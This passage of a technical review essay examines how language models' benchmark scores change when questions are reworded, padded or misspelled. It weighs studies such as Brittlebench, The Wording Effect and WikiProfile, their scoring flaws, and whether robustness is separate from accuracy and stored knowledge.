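Gains and losses can cancel in the average, so counting the questions on which a model's result changes is more informative. But not every change involves a correct answer, because Faghih and colleagues labelled results as correct, incorrect or not attempted. On SimpleQA, GPT-3.5's result on the original wording differed from its most frequent result across wordings on 21.8% of the questions. It was correct on only 9.1% of questions when scored on the original wording and 6.8% when scored on the most frequent result, so changes to or from a correct answer can account for at most 15.9% of the questions. On at least another 5.9%, the result changed between incorrect and not attempted.

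Thakur, An and colleagues (2026), in *The Wording Effect*, count gains and losses separately. They tested eight open-weight models on 500 problems each from GSM8K, MMLU and MATH-Hard, a set of difficult mathematics problems. One language model rewrote the problems, a second discarded rewritings that changed the answer, and a third marked the replies. About 20 rewritings per problem survived on average. A loss is a problem that the model gets right in the original wording and wrong in at least one rewriting, and a gain is the reverse. This gives a range around the usual score:

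best case = original accuracy + gains

worst case = original accuracy − losses

Phi-4, for example, scored 93.4% on the original GSM8K problems, with a worst case of 38.2% and a best case of 99.2%. Across all models and tests, the gap between the best and worst cases averaged 74.7 points.

From these data, Thakur and colleagues conclude that sensitivity to phrasing does not fade as models improve but "changes sign": weak models tend to gain more than they lose, and strong ones lose more than they gain. The difference between losses and gains has a correlation of 0.98 with original accuracy. But a model can't lose more correct answers than it has, and Phi-4 had only 6.6 points left to gain. Suppose that all models lost the same fraction *L* of their correct answers and recovered the same fraction *G* of their wrong ones. Then:

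losses − gains = *L* × *a* − *G* × (1 − *a*) = (*L* + *G*) × *a* − *G*

This is a straight line that rises with accuracy *a*, even though the models are equally sensitive by assumption. The correlation therefore can't show that stronger models depend more on wording.

Dividing each model's losses by the number of answers it originally had right gives a fairer comparison. On GSM8K, the published figures work out as follows for six of the eight models:

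| Model | Original accuracy | Worst case | Share of correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 94.8% | 38.0% | 60% |
| Phi-4 | 93.4% | 38.2% | 59% |
| Granite-3.3-8B | 86.2% | 15.2% | 82% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 82.6% | 18.8% | 77% |
| Mistral-7B | 48.4% | 2.8% | 94% |
| Granite-34B-Code | 48.0% | 1.4% | 97% |

On this measure, the strongest models are the least fragile. The pattern is the same on MATH-Hard, where losses are 74% for the two strongest models and 100% for the two weakest, but the trend is weak on MMLU. The study's data therefore support the view that robustness grows with mastery more than its headline suggests. Still, a model that is right 93% of the time but can lose 59% of those correct answers when questions are reworded is far from robust.

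The size of these losses depends partly on the method. The number of rewritings per problem ranged from 3 to 92, and each one gives a model another chance to fail. A single rewriting reveals only 30% of the problems that change under the full set. Replacing the models that wrote, checked and marked the rewritings cut average losses from 46% to between 34% and 36%, although the ranking of the tested models hardly changed.

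Some rewritings may also have damaged the problems. No human checked whether the rewritten problems kept the same answers, and some of the methods remove content or add ambiguity. The most harmful method, which turned 49% of correct answers into wrong ones, splits a problem into a series of smaller questions. In the paper's example, which asks for the total thickness of four books, Phi-4 replied that it had too little information. The paper prints an extract of the rewritten problem, which contains questions about the books but none of their measurements. If the full version also left out the measurements, Phi-4's reply was correct.

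### When the marking is at fault

A model can also look brittle because the scoring software marks correct answers as wrong. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that this explains much of the sensitivity to prompts reported in earlier work. They tested seven models on six benchmarks, using 12 prompt templates, and scored the replies in two ways. The conventional methods extract an answer by fixed rules or, for multiple choice, compare the probabilities that the model assigns to the options. In the alternative method, another language model judges whether the reply matches the reference answer.

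Under conventional marking, Gemma-2's accuracy on ARC-Challenge ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With a model as judge, the standard deviation was half a point. (The paper gives the range under the judge as 17 points, which is impossible with so small a standard deviation. The correct figure is probably 1.7.) On MATH, where the conventional marking software could already recognise equivalent expressions, the two methods gave similarly stable results. This supports the explanation that the instability comes from poor marking rules.

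Hua and colleagues have shown that average accuracy is stable across templates, but their main measure can't detect changes in individual items that cancel out in the average. Model B, which has an 80% chance of being right on every attempt, would score close to 80% under every template on a test of 1,000 items, with a standard deviation of only about 1.3 points. It would look very robust by this measure, although it would get almost no item right every time.

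In their own check with human markers, individual answers did change between templates. For each benchmark, people marked one model's replies to 50 questions under all 12 templates. Correctness was the same under every template for 73% of the questions overall, but for only 52% on GPQA. The share was highest, at 88%, for GPT-4.1 mini on SimpleQA. This is probably another case of consistent failure, since the model answered only 16% of SimpleQA questions correctly in Faghih and colleagues' study.

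No one seems to have published a direct reply to Hua and colleagues, but later work supports part of their case. *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering* (2026) compares a strict prompt that requires a fixed answer format with a permissive one that doesn't. A backup rule for reading free text added 8.5 points to the score under the permissive prompt and nothing under the strict one. The paper does not estimate the prompt's effect on accuracy, because the prompt determines the format and the format affects how answers are scored.

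*The Calibration Floor* (2026) reports a similar problem in small and medium-sized models that revise their own answers. Changing the instructions affected formatting errors much more than content errors. One longer instruction made replies run out of space before they reached the marker that introduces the final answer. The paper warns that changing a prompt can affect reasoning as well as format, so this comparison alone doesn't establish the cause.

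Language models used as judges can also be sensitive to their prompts, and Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, offer a benchmark for measuring this. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) warns that individual judgments can differ even when the overall results are similar, which might explain why earlier studies found judges robust. This is less of a concern for Hua and colleagues, who gave the judge a reference answer and found that it agreed closely with human markers.

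Better scoring doesn't remove all the inconsistency. Faghih and colleagues counted equivalent numbers such as 0.25 and 1/4 as the same answer, and even the strongest models they tested were inconsistent on GSM8K.

Marking errors could affect the main studies on both sides. Romanou and colleagues' software accepts a multiple-choice answer only inside a particular tag. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues compare replies as text after removing differences in capitals and surrounding spaces, so "yes" and "The answer is yes" would count as different answers. This could affect the gap between the two gpt-oss models. At 94% accuracy on BoolQ, the smaller one gave about 144 wrong answers out of 2,400, which broke unanimity on 44 of the 100 items. Those items therefore had an average of at most about three wrong replies in 24, and the published scores don't show whether the model gave a different answer in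 those replies or the same answer in a different form.

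## Do equally capable models differ in robustness?

On BoolQ, the two gpt-oss models have almost the same accuracy but differ widely in robustness, although faulty marking could explain part of the gap. One pair of models on one test is weak evidence that robustness is a separate property. Better evidence would come from testing many equally accurate models on the same items with the same perturbations. None of the studies below selected models for equal accuracy, but most report each model's accuracy, so we can look for matched pairs in their tables.

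### Eight models under the same perturbations

Brittlebench, which Romanou and colleagues released in March 2026 and revised that October, offers the most detailed comparison. It applies its four groups of perturbation to six multiple-choice benchmarks (MMLU, GPQA, TruthfulQA, ARC, MathQA and LogiQA) and two that take free-form answers (GSM8K and the programming test HumanEval). The researchers tested six open-weight models from the Qwen 3 and Llama 3 families and two leading commercial models of 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, in more than 1,800 runs. They ran GPT-5 with minimal thinking, which allows very little intermediate text before the answer. The language model that checked the riskiest perturbations classified the necessary information as intact in 99.8% of cases, and three human experts who labelled a smaller sample agreed with it 94% of the time.

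On the multiple-choice tests, the models' accuracy and their accuracy drops, in percentage points, were:

| Model | Accuracy on original | Word manipulation | Padding | Augmentation | Paraphrasing | Average drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-32b | 81.5% | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 3.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.6% | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 2.58 |
| Qwen-8b | 78.5% | 8.5 | 16.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 6.63 |
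| Qwen-4b | 75.7% | 9.3 | 7.2 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 4.60 |
| GPT-5 (minimal thinking) | 74.0% | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 | 5.13 |
| Llama 3.3-70b | 66.4% | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 | 4.23 |
| Llama 3.1-70b | 64.7% | 7.1 | 10.5 | 5.3 | 0.0 | 5.72 |
| Llama 3.1-8b | 43.5% | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 | 11.45 |

Each group's figure is the drop under its most damaging perturbation, and the last column averages the four groups. The averages are therefore larger than the drop a typical perturbation causes.

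Accuracy matters, since the weakest model, Llama 3.1-8b, has by far the largest drop. Across all eight models, the correlation between accuracy and average drop is −0.85. Without Llama 3.1-8b it is only −0.30, which is too uncertain with seven models to show whether accuracy still matters. More accurate models also don't always lose less. Qwen-32b is the most accurate model, but Claude Opus 4.5 has a smaller drop. Qwen-8b loses more than Qwen-4b, which is smaller and less accurate, and more than Llama 3.3-70b, which is 12 points less accurate.

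### Two models at 78.5%

Claude Opus 4.5 and Qwen-8b are the closest match in the table. Their accuracy differs by 0.14 points, yet Qwen-8b's average drop is more than twice as large. That is just what we would expect if robustness were a separate property. The results for individual perturbations complicate the picture:

| Accuracy drop in points | Claude Opus 4.5 | Qwen-8b |
|---|---|---|
| Typos | 4.3 | 8.5 |
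| Runs of extra spaces | 6.5 | 1.2 |
| Quotation marks at both ends | 1.9 | 16.5 |
| Average of all 15 perturbations | 1.5 | 2.4 |
| Average without the quotation marks | 1.5 | 1.4 |

Nearly all of the difference between Claude and Qwen-8b in the overall average comes from one perturbation, which puts five quotation marks at each end of the prompt. The effect doesn't depend on a single benchmark. When Romanou and colleagues resampled the six benchmarks, the 95% interval for the drop in score from this padding was 0.2 to 4.8 points for Claude and 10.4 to 24.4 for Qwen-8b. Over the other 14 perturbations, the two models are equally robust on average but have different weaknesses. Typos hurt Qwen-8b about twice as much as Claude, and extra spaces hurt Claude about five times as much as Qwen-8b.

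The pair is therefore good evidence that equally accurate models can react differently to a particular perturbation, but weaker evidence that robustness is a general trait and that one model has more of it.

Some of the losses may also be formatting errors, since a model that leaves out the required answer tag is marked wrong even if it picks the right option. Llama 3.1-8b almost certainly did this often, because when its prompts contained worked examples, quotation marks cut its accuracy from 33% to 11%, below the 20–25% expected from random guessing among four or five options. Qwen-8b still scored 62% with quotation marks, so we can't tell from its accuracy how many of its errors were missing tags. Leaving out a required tag is a real failure for anyone whose software depends on it, but it is weak evidence about whether the model knew the answer.

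The two models are also probably not equally capable. Claude Opus 4.5 is much stronger on harder work, so equal scores here may only mean that these six tests fail to separate them. Scores also depend on test conditions. On MMLU, GPT-5 mini scored 80% in one of the studies discussed below and 91% in another, so two models that match under one set of instructions might not match under another.

GPT-5 and Qwen-4b are also nearly matched, at 74.0% and 75.7%, and their average drops are similar, but their weaknesses again differ. Paraphrasing lowers GPT-5's score by up to 5.7 points and Qwen-4b's by 1.2, while padding lowers them by 0.8 and 7.2. Oddly, every perturbation outside the padding group lowers GPT-5's score by 3.5 to 5.7 points, except typos and deleted function words, which lower it more. Even extra spaces around punctuation lower it by 3.7 points, compared with 0.2 for Claude. Such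 a uniform loss could come from a difference between batches of runs, which Romanou and colleagues can't rule out because they ran each prompt only once.

Having only a single run matters less for most of the other averages, because random changes in individual answers largely cancel over thousands of questions. It still inflates the drops slightly, because choosing the worst perturbation in each group favors scores that are low by chance.

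The free-form tests show larger losses, some for mundane reasons. On HumanEval, word manipulation cut Qwen-32b's score from 37% to 1% and Llama 3.3-70b's from 48% to 2%, because the models copied the stray spaces into their code, which then would not run. On GSM8K, padding cut Qwen-32b's score from 65% to 20%, but Llama 3.3-70b's only from 54% to 49%. This large difference between the models is hard to interpret, because Faghih and colleagues measured 94% for Qwen-3 32B on the same test. Qwen-32b's starting score of 65% therefore suggests that prompting or marking was already causing problems before the padding was added.

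### Changes in ranking and in single answers

If some models lose more than others, a perturbation can change which model ranks first. Romanou and colleagues ranked the six open-weight models on each task before and after each perturbation, and the ranking changed in 63% of cases. That figure overstates the disruption because it counts even a single swap between neighbouring models, which can happen by chance when their scores are similar. One such swap lowers the rank correlation from 1 to 0.94. Adding spaces around punctuation barely changed the order, with an average correlation of 0.91. Quotation marks and line breaks changed it substantially, with average correlations of 0.67 and 0.63.

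The models also differ in within-item variance, which makes up about half of the total variation in correctness for most of the open-weight models and over 25% for the commercial ones. Accuracy alone doesn't explain this difference, since Qwen-4b is about as accurate as GPT-5 but is among the models where the share is about half or more. The single run is a more serious limit here than for the average drops, because random changes of answer all add to within-item variance instead of cancelling out. Comparing shares between models also assumes that their answers are about equally random.

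They conclude from these figures that robustness "cannot be inferred from mean performance alone". Mean performance indeed doesn't predict robustness exactly, but anyone guessing which of the eight models in the table was the most fragile could have picked it from its accuracy.

### What step-by-step reasoning changes

Telling a model to reason step by step before answering can also change its accuracy without changing the model itself. Romanou and colleagues tried this with Claude Opus 4.5 on the six multiple-choice tests, using typos, deleted function words and extra spaces.

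| | Accuracy on original | Accuracy on perturbed | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without step-by-step reasoning | 92.00% | 89.21% | 2.79 points |
| With step-by-step reasoning | 93.02% | 90.64% | 2.38 points |

They conclude that reasoning raises accuracy but only weakly protects against perturbations. The small improvement may not be a gain in robustness, because the perturbations increased Claude's errors by about the same proportion with and without reasoning. The error rate rose from 8.0% to 10.8% without reasoning and from 7.0% to 9.4% with it, increases of 35% and 34%. This fits the one-ability model of the previous section, in which greater ability shrinks the drop without any separate change in robustness. However, the evidence comes only from Claude, which was already near the top of these tests.

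The 92% here is far above the 78.6% in the main table. This analysis counts every question equally, which gives the largest benchmark the most weight, and it leaves out questions for which the software could not extract an answer. The same three perturbations lowered Claude's score by an average of 5.1 points in the main results but only 2.8 here. Some of the drop in the main results may therefore come from answers the software could not extract, although the change in weighting could also explain the difference.

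To find out why reasoning helps so little, the researchers had GPT-5 grade the reasoning from 0 to 100. Perturbations lowered the grade by about two points, and reasoning with higher grades more often led to correct answers. The researchers suggest that reasoning protects a model only as long as the perturbation leaves the reasoning intact. The link between grades and correct answers is weaker than it looks, because the grader's instructions included the correct answer. The researchers told GPT-5 to ignore whether the model was right, but the answer could still have affected its grades.

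### Do more accurate models lose more?

Some researchers go further and argue that the best models are the most fragile. *Forget What You Know about LLMs Evaluations* (Cohen-Inger, Elisha et al., 2025) used language models to rephrase about 14,000 MMLU questions without changing the answer options. Its method, C-BOD, flags a model as overfitted to the benchmark if the questions it gets right only in the original wording outnumber those it gets right only in the new wording by more than chance would explain. This test does not establish whether familiarity with the published questions causes the losses.

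Among 27 open-weight models, the number of correct answers fell by 2.15% on average with one set of rephrasings, and the drop tended to be larger for more accurate models. Cohen-Inger and colleagues call this a paradox, but at least part of the explanation is that the weakest models were already close to chance. MMLU questions have four options, so guessing scores 25%, and Llama 1B, which scored 28%, had little room to fall and lost almost nothing. Among the 13 open models that scored above 60%, the correlation between accuracy and the size of the drop is about −0.1. The five GPT models show the opposite trend. The most accurate, GPT-5 mini, scored 90.6% and lost the least, 2.4%, while GPT-4o mini scored 75.0% and lost the most, 3.5%.

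The study did not hold accuracy fixed, but its table includes some pairs of models with similar accuracy. Yi-9B scored 66.4% and Apollo-7B 67.8%. Rephrasing by Claude 3.5 Haiku lowered their scores by 1.2 and 2.4 points, respectively, and rephrasing by a DeepSeek model lowered them by 1.2 and 2.8 points. The difference is more credible because it appears in both sets. Such comparisons need care, however, because the table has errors. Two pairs of models have identical results in the DeepSeek columns, and one model's accuracy rises slightly even though the same row shows a loss of 320 correct answers.

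*Same Meaning, Different Scores* (Kostić, Fallon and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models on MMLU, on SQuAD, where the answer is a phrase in a given passage, and on AMEGA, a set of open-ended clinical questions. One kind of perturbation replaced words with synonyms, and the other changed the grammar, for example from active to passive. On MMLU, synonyms lowered scores by an average of 7.7 points and grammatical changes by 1.6. The drop from synonyms tended to be larger for larger models on MMLU (a correlation of 0.84 between size and drop), but smaller for larger models on SQuAD (−0.47) and AMEGA (−0.67).

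The MMLU result again depends on how far a model's original accuracy is above chance, which is 25%. The eight models that scored between 55% and 70% lost 17–24% of that margin, and the eight that scored 80% or more lost 15–17%. By this measure, the stronger models are slightly less fragile.

Kostić and colleagues did not hold accuracy fixed either, but the models in their data with similar accuracy were about equally robust, which supports the other side of the dispute. Five models from three developers scored between 80.0% and 81.4% on MMLU. Synonyms lowered their scores by 8.3 to 9.6 points, and grammatical changes lowered them by 1.6 to 2.3 points. The ranking of all 23 models on MMLU hardly changed, but a ranking is easier to preserve when accuracy varies as widely as it did here, from 13% to 86%.

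Flaws in the rewritten test items could also explain why models lose similar numbers of points. In the researchers' own example, the answer to a question about Abraham Maslow is "Hierarchy of needs", the standard name of his theory. The synonym version changes it to "Ladder of necessities", even though the rewriting model was instructed to preserve technical terms. A student who knew the theory by name might hesitate too. If many items had this flaw, every competent model would lose a similar number of points, regardless of its robustness.

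Thakur and colleagues found that models with similar accuracy can differ in robustness, but don't always. On GSM8K, GPT-OSS-20B and Phi-4 had similar accuracy and almost identical worst-case results. Qwen2.5-7B and Granite-3.3-8B were also close in accuracy, at 87.6% and 86.2%, but Qwen answered 27.6% of the problems correctly in every wording, while Granite did so for 15.2%. With 500 problems, a gap that size is unlikely to be due to chance.

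They also compared answers given with similar confidence, measured as the average probability of the words the models generated. Among correct answers with at least 95% confidence, rewording the question made 13% wrong in the most robust model and 26% wrong in the least robust. So models can differ in robustness even when their measured confidence is similar, although a 95% probability may not mean the same thing in two models.

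Yet the models largely agreed on which of the 32 kinds of rewording did the most damage, with an average rank correlation of 0.77 between pairs of models. Their overall losses differ too much to support Thakur and colleagues' conclusion that fragility belongs "to the rephrasing and not to the model". But the agreement contrasts with Brittlebench, where a perturbation that barely affected one model could severely harm another's performance. Perhaps the effect of changes such as stray spaces and quotation marks depends more on the details of a model's training and on how its software splits text into pieces, while a confusing rewording is harder for any model. If so, equally accurate models should differ most clearly under surface noise, as they do in the data so far.

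### Robustness in multi-step tasks

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, extend the comparison to agents, which are programs that use a language model to carry out a task in several steps with tools such as a web browser. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. One benchmark was GAIA, with 165 research and file-handling tasks at three levels of difficulty. The other was τ-bench, in which the agent handles requests from airline customers. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the 26 verified ones. Each agent attempted every task five times in the original wording and also received five paraphrases of it. The score for prompt robustness is:

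prompt robustness = accuracy on paraphrases ÷ accuracy on originals, capped at 1

An agent that completes 60% of the original tasks and 48% of the paraphrased ones scores 0.8. Similar ratios measure robustness to tool failures and to changes in the environment, such as new date formats.

The models differed substantially in prompt robustness, and the latest were generally somewhat better. Larger models were also generally more robust, but often less consistent across repeated runs of the same task. Most models scored close to 1 on robustness to tool failures and to changes in the environment. On GAIA, none of the robustness scores varied systematically with difficulty, and the researchers suggest that robustness is "largely orthogonal to task complexity".

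Robustness can rise with size and still be unrelated to difficulty, because the first comparison is between models and the second is between tasks for the same model. In this invented example, both hold exactly:

| Accuracy, original → paraphrased | Easy tasks | Medium tasks | Hard tasks | Ratio at every level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller model | 60% → 48% | 40% → 32% | 20% → 16% | 0.80 |
| Larger model | 80% → 76% | 60% → 57% | 40% → 38% | 0.95 |

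Paraphrasing eliminates a fifth of the smaller model's successes and a twentieth of the larger model's at every level of difficulty. The larger model is more robust, and neither is more robust on easy tasks than on hard ones.

This pattern conflicts with Ashury-Tahan and colleagues' view that a model should be steadier on tasks it finds easy. The one-ability model makes the same prediction, because only the margin between ability and difficulty matters, so an easier task should help as much as a better model. If paraphrasing made every task harder by half a unit on the scale used in the previous section, the ratio would be 0.93 for tasks with an original accuracy of 88% and 0.76 for tasks at 50%. Ratios would be higher for both larger models and easier tasks, but Rabanser and colleagues found this trend only for larger models.

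The lack of a trend with difficulty means little for tool failures and changes in the environment, because those scores are near their maximum everywhere and have almost no room to vary. Prompt robustness scores do vary, but the samples are small, especially once the GAIA tasks are split into three levels.

The cap also biases scores downward, because luck on the paraphrases can lower an agent's score but can't raise it above 1. On the 26 τ-bench tasks, assuming one run per paraphrase, the ratio compares 130 attempts with another 130. An agent unaffected by paraphrasing, with an independent 50% chance of success on each attempt, would score about 0.95 on average. One with a 90% chance would score about 0.98. If larger models are also more accurate, this effect could account for part of the rise in robustness with model size. It is less likely to explain the absence of a trend with difficulty,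 because the cap should lower scores on hard tasks and so create such a trend.

A larger problem is that the ratio compares averages, in which gains and losses can cancel. Hard tasks may well produce many of both, since an agent that succeeds about half the time can easily succeed or fail on any given attempt. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues' count of unanimous items would reflect those changes, so both studies could be right about their own scores. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues also excluded tool-using tasks from their claim.

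Rabanser and colleagues did not compare agents matched for accuracy. They argue that equally accurate agents can differ in reliability, since one may always fail the same tasks while another fails different tasks on each run, but they offer this only as an illustration. They also used only one program to run the agents on each benchmark, and another might have produced different results. Their study still gives good reason to doubt that robustness depends only on how easy a task is. The matched pairs in the other studies give more direct evidence that equally accurate models can differ in robustness. That evidence is strongest for particular perturbations, such as the quotation marks that lowered Qwen-8b's score by 16 points and Claude's by two.

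## Is a robust answer simply a well-stored fact?

Qwen-8b's 16-point drop from quotation marks is weak evidence about which facts it holds, because multiple-choice scores also depend on reading, reasoning and formatting. The strict form of the claim that robustness comes with knowledge is only about facts. It is that a model that has firmly stored a fact will give it however the question is worded. To test this, researchers need evidence that the model has stored the fact, and that evidence can't depend on the question the model got wrong. Calderon and colleagues built the WikiProfile benchmark to provide it.

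### Ten questions about one fact

WikiProfile covers 2,150 facts from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia articles. A pipeline based on Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the facts, wrote ten questions about each and used web searches to find questions with more than one answer. A fact was dropped if any of its questions failed. The researchers asked 13 models every question eight times with thinking and eight times without, collecting about 4.5 million answers.

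Their own full example concerns a Scottish band called Love and Money. Adapted to the first concert by Oasis, the ten questions might look like this:

| What it tests | Form | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Encoding | Completion | A passage about Oasis that stops at "played their first gig at" |
| Encoding | Question after the passage | The same passage without its last sentence, then "At which club did Oasis play their first gig?" |
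| Direct recall | Close to the source | At which club did Oasis play their first gig? |
| Direct recall | Natural | Where did Oasis play their first show? |
| Reverse recall | Close to the source | Which band formed in Manchester in 1991 played their first gig at the Boardwalk club? |
| Reverse recall | Natural | Who were the Manchester band that started out at the Boardwalk in 1991? |
| Recognition | Multiple choice (four versions) | Each of the four recall questions, with four clubs or four bands to choose from |

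The reverse questions include the year and the city because other bands may also have debuted at the Boardwalk. The pipeline adds details for the same reason, such as the director's name in a question about a film that premiered at a festival in Rome.

The multiple-choice versions show whether a model can at least recognise an answer that it can't produce.

### Stored but not recalled

GPT-5 and the Gemini 3 models encode 95–98% of the facts. Without thinking, they fail to recall about a quarter to a third of all the facts, and with thinking they still fail to recall 11–12%. If "stored" just means encoded, the strict claim that a robust answer is simply a well-stored fact is false.

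The definitions account for some of this gap, because a fact counts as encoded if the model passes one question out of two, but counts as known only if it passes four out of four. A model with an independent 90% chance of passing each question would encode 99% of the facts and know only 66%, even though every question was equally hard. Results for questions about the same fact are not independent, so the effect should be smaller in practice. Still, comparisons that apply the same definitions to different facts are better evidence.

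One such comparison is between facts from the most-visited fifth of the Wikipedia pages and facts from the least-visited fifth. For Gemini 3 Pro, the results were:

| | Popular facts | Rare facts | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoded | 99.5% | 94.5% | 5 points |
| Recalled without thinking, among encoded facts | 84.6% | 63.3% | 21 points |

Multiplying the two rows shows that the model both encodes and directly recalls about 84% of the popular facts and 60% of the rare ones. If it encoded rare facts as often as popular ones, this 24-point gap would shrink only to 21 points. The model encodes most of the rare facts but has more trouble recalling them directly than it does popular ones.

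A defender of the strict claim could reply that rare facts are stored, but weakly. The encoding test gives the model a passage of about 100 words and records only a pass or a fail, so a weakly stored fact and a strongly stored one can get the same result. On this view, a fact is hard to recall because it is weakly stored, and the popularity gap can't rule that out.

Comparing direct and reverse questions avoids part of this problem, because both concern the same fact. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of its encoded facts on direct questions and 74% on reverse ones. In the multiple-choice versions, however, nine of the 13 models did better on reverse questions than on direct ones, and the other four did about equally well on both. Calderon and colleagues infer that the models store the link in both directions but have difficulty producing the answer in one of them.

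However, recognition is an easier test than recall, and a model may pass it by elimination or with a weaker link than recall needs. In the Love and Money example, the reverse question asks which band a bassist formed with three former members of Friends Again, and one of the wrong options is Friends Again, which a model could rule out from the wording alone. Reversing a question also changes its correct answer, so these failures distinguish recall from storage but don't show that a harmless rewording would change a model's answer.

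Larger models mainly store more facts. In the Gemma 3 family, going from 1 billion to 27 billion parameters cut encoding failures from 85% to 23%, while recall failures made up a growing share of the errors. Some of that growth was unavoidable, because a model can only fail to recall what it has encoded, and the smallest model encoded at most 15% of the facts. The figures show that adding parameters reduces encoding failures more reliably than recall failures, but not that larger models are worse at recall.

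### What thinking recovers

A model that gives the right answer only after thinking may have stored the fact all along. In models trained to think, such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3, thinking recovered 40–65% of the facts they had encoded but could not recall without thinking, compared with less than 20% of the facts they had not encoded. Thinking also helped most where recall was weakest. GPT-5 gained 19 points on reverse questions and 12 on direct ones, which reduced the gap from 9 points to 2. For Gemini 3 Pro, the gap between popular and rare facts fell from about 21 points to 12.5.

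Calderon and colleagues consider three explanations for why thinking helps a model answer correctly. Thinking might make the replies more varied, so that one happens to be right. It might let the model work out the answer from other facts, such as that Oasis came from Manchester and that new bands there often played at the Boardwalk. Or it might help the model find the stored answer by first bringing up related details.

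The models trained to think more often got nearly all eight replies correct. Greater variety could make it more likely that at least one reply in eight is correct, but not that nearly all are, so the researchers reject variety as the main explanation. They favour the explanation that thinking helps a model retrieve facts rather than infer them, because each fact takes only one step to state. They concede that inference might also work better for encoded facts, since a model that lacks a fact may lack related facts too.

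The Gemma 3 models had no special training in thinking. When told to reason step by step, they became more likely to be right at least once in eight replies but less likely to be right nearly every time. Thinking made the facts easier to reach but the answers less consistent, which is hard to explain if access to a fact and robustness are the same thing.

Some of the recoveries are also due to luck. A model with a 50% chance of answering a question correctly will get at least five replies out of eight right 36% of the time, so asking the model again with no thinking would recover some facts too. With thinking, the model also fails to recall a few facts that it recalled without it.

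### The null result for wording

Rarity and direction change which fact or which answer a model has to supply. Calderon and colleagues changed only the wording, comparing questions that stayed close to the source text with natural rephrasings. They tested 13 models, with and without thinking, on four pairs of question types. None of the 104 tests found a statistically significant difference after correction for the number of tests.

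This null result deserves as much weight as the recall failures because it is the part of the study that directly tests perturbation robustness. It favours the strict claim, since whether a model could recall a stored fact depended on how rare the fact was and on the direction of the question but not, in this study, on the question's wording.

However, the tests compare overall success rates, in which gains and losses can cancel. The correction is also strict enough that a difference of four or five points in only one model could have gone undetected, according to a rough calculation that treats the two wordings as separate samples. And both wordings are clean, fluent English, so the result doesn't extend to typos or padding.

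Individual answers do change with wording in other studies, including Faghih and colleagues' test of GPT-4.1 on SimpleQA. Elazar and colleagues found a similar pattern in 2021. BERT-large gave the right answer in at least one wording for 65.7% of their facts, but in every wording for only 29.5%. Its answers were more consistent for facts it got right at least once, but even then they agreed in only 65.2% of pairs of wordings, compared with 48.1% for the other facts.

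WikiProfile's rephrasings also generally keep the names of people and things, but changing a name can change whether a model answers correctly. Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, changed only the subject's name in each question. They used about 16,000 alternative names from Wikipedia's redirect pages, which, for example, send a search for "NYT" to the article on The New York Times. Across 13 models, changes in spelling, accents or punctuation rarely made a difference, but aliases and abbreviations often did. Pythia-12B, an older open model, correctly gave David Guetta's occupation as DJ but said that Jack Back, a pseudonym of his, was an actor.

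A model may fail in this way because it lacks a second fact, such as that Jack Back is David Guetta, rather than because it can't access the first. Robustness wouldn't supply the missing fact. When asked directly whether two names belonged to the same entity, Pythia-12B did only modestly well. But the names don't behave like separate entries in a memory. Accuracy depended both on how often a particular name appeared in the training text and on how often the entity appeared under any name. For the standard names, the entity's total frequency predicted accuracy better than the frequency of the name itself.

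### Misreading the question

Before a model can retrieve a fact, it has to work out what the question means. If "Boardwalk" is misspelled as "Boadrwlak", the model may not recognise the club, even if the stored link between the club and Oasis is intact.

Tsuji, Hiraoka and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors*, gave models dictionary definitions, such as "a young swan", and asked for the word, in this case "cygnet". They kept only the items that each model answered correctly, then inserted a stray character into the most important part of each definition. Accuracy fell from 100% to 86% for the 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, but only to 95% for the 27-billion-parameter version. Missing vocabulary can't explain these losses, because each model had already produced the words from the clean definitions.

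Tsuji and colleagues also identified the 0.5% of neurons, the small computing units inside a model, that responded most specifically to typos. Switching these off in the smallest Gemma 2 model cut accuracy from 86% to 73% on definitions with typos and from 100% to 84% on clean ones. Switching off the same number of random neurons had little effect. The neurons that help to repair typos apparently also help with reading in general, so this kind of robustness is not a separate part that could be removed without harming the rest of the model.

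Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, suspect that the stored knowledge itself is fragile. They trained small classifiers, called probes, to tell from a model's internal activity whether a statement it had read was true. Then they altered the statements with typos, stray punctuation, unusual word order or translation into French and Spanish, and trained new probes on the altered versions. They scored each probe by how often it ranked a random true statement above a random false one, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

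For simple statements of fact, the probes for Llama 3.1 8B scored at least 0.96 at first. Their scores fell as the statements became less like the model's training text, which Haller and colleagues estimated from the probability the model assigned to each statement. On MMLU, the probes' scores fell at least as steeply for questions the model answered correctly as for the full set. The researchers conclude that fragile internal knowledge probably plays a key role in fragile test results. If they are right, a correct answer on a benchmark is not good evidence that the model has stored the fact well.

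But misreading would produce the same decline. If a model can't tell which city a garbled statement names, its internal activity can't reflect whether the statement is true. The translations are better evidence because they are ordinary sentences, and they weakened the signal considerably even though the model did not assign them lower probability. But errors in the automatic translation, or the model's weaker French and Spanish, could also explain this.

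Whether larger models seem more robust also depends on the measure. The probes made the 70-billion-parameter Llama model look the most fragile, while asking models whether a statement was true suggested that larger ones were slightly more robust.

These findings don't contradict WikiProfile's null result. A natural rephrasing of a question is still ordinary English, while most of Haller and colleagues' changes moved the text much further from anything likely to be in the model's training data.

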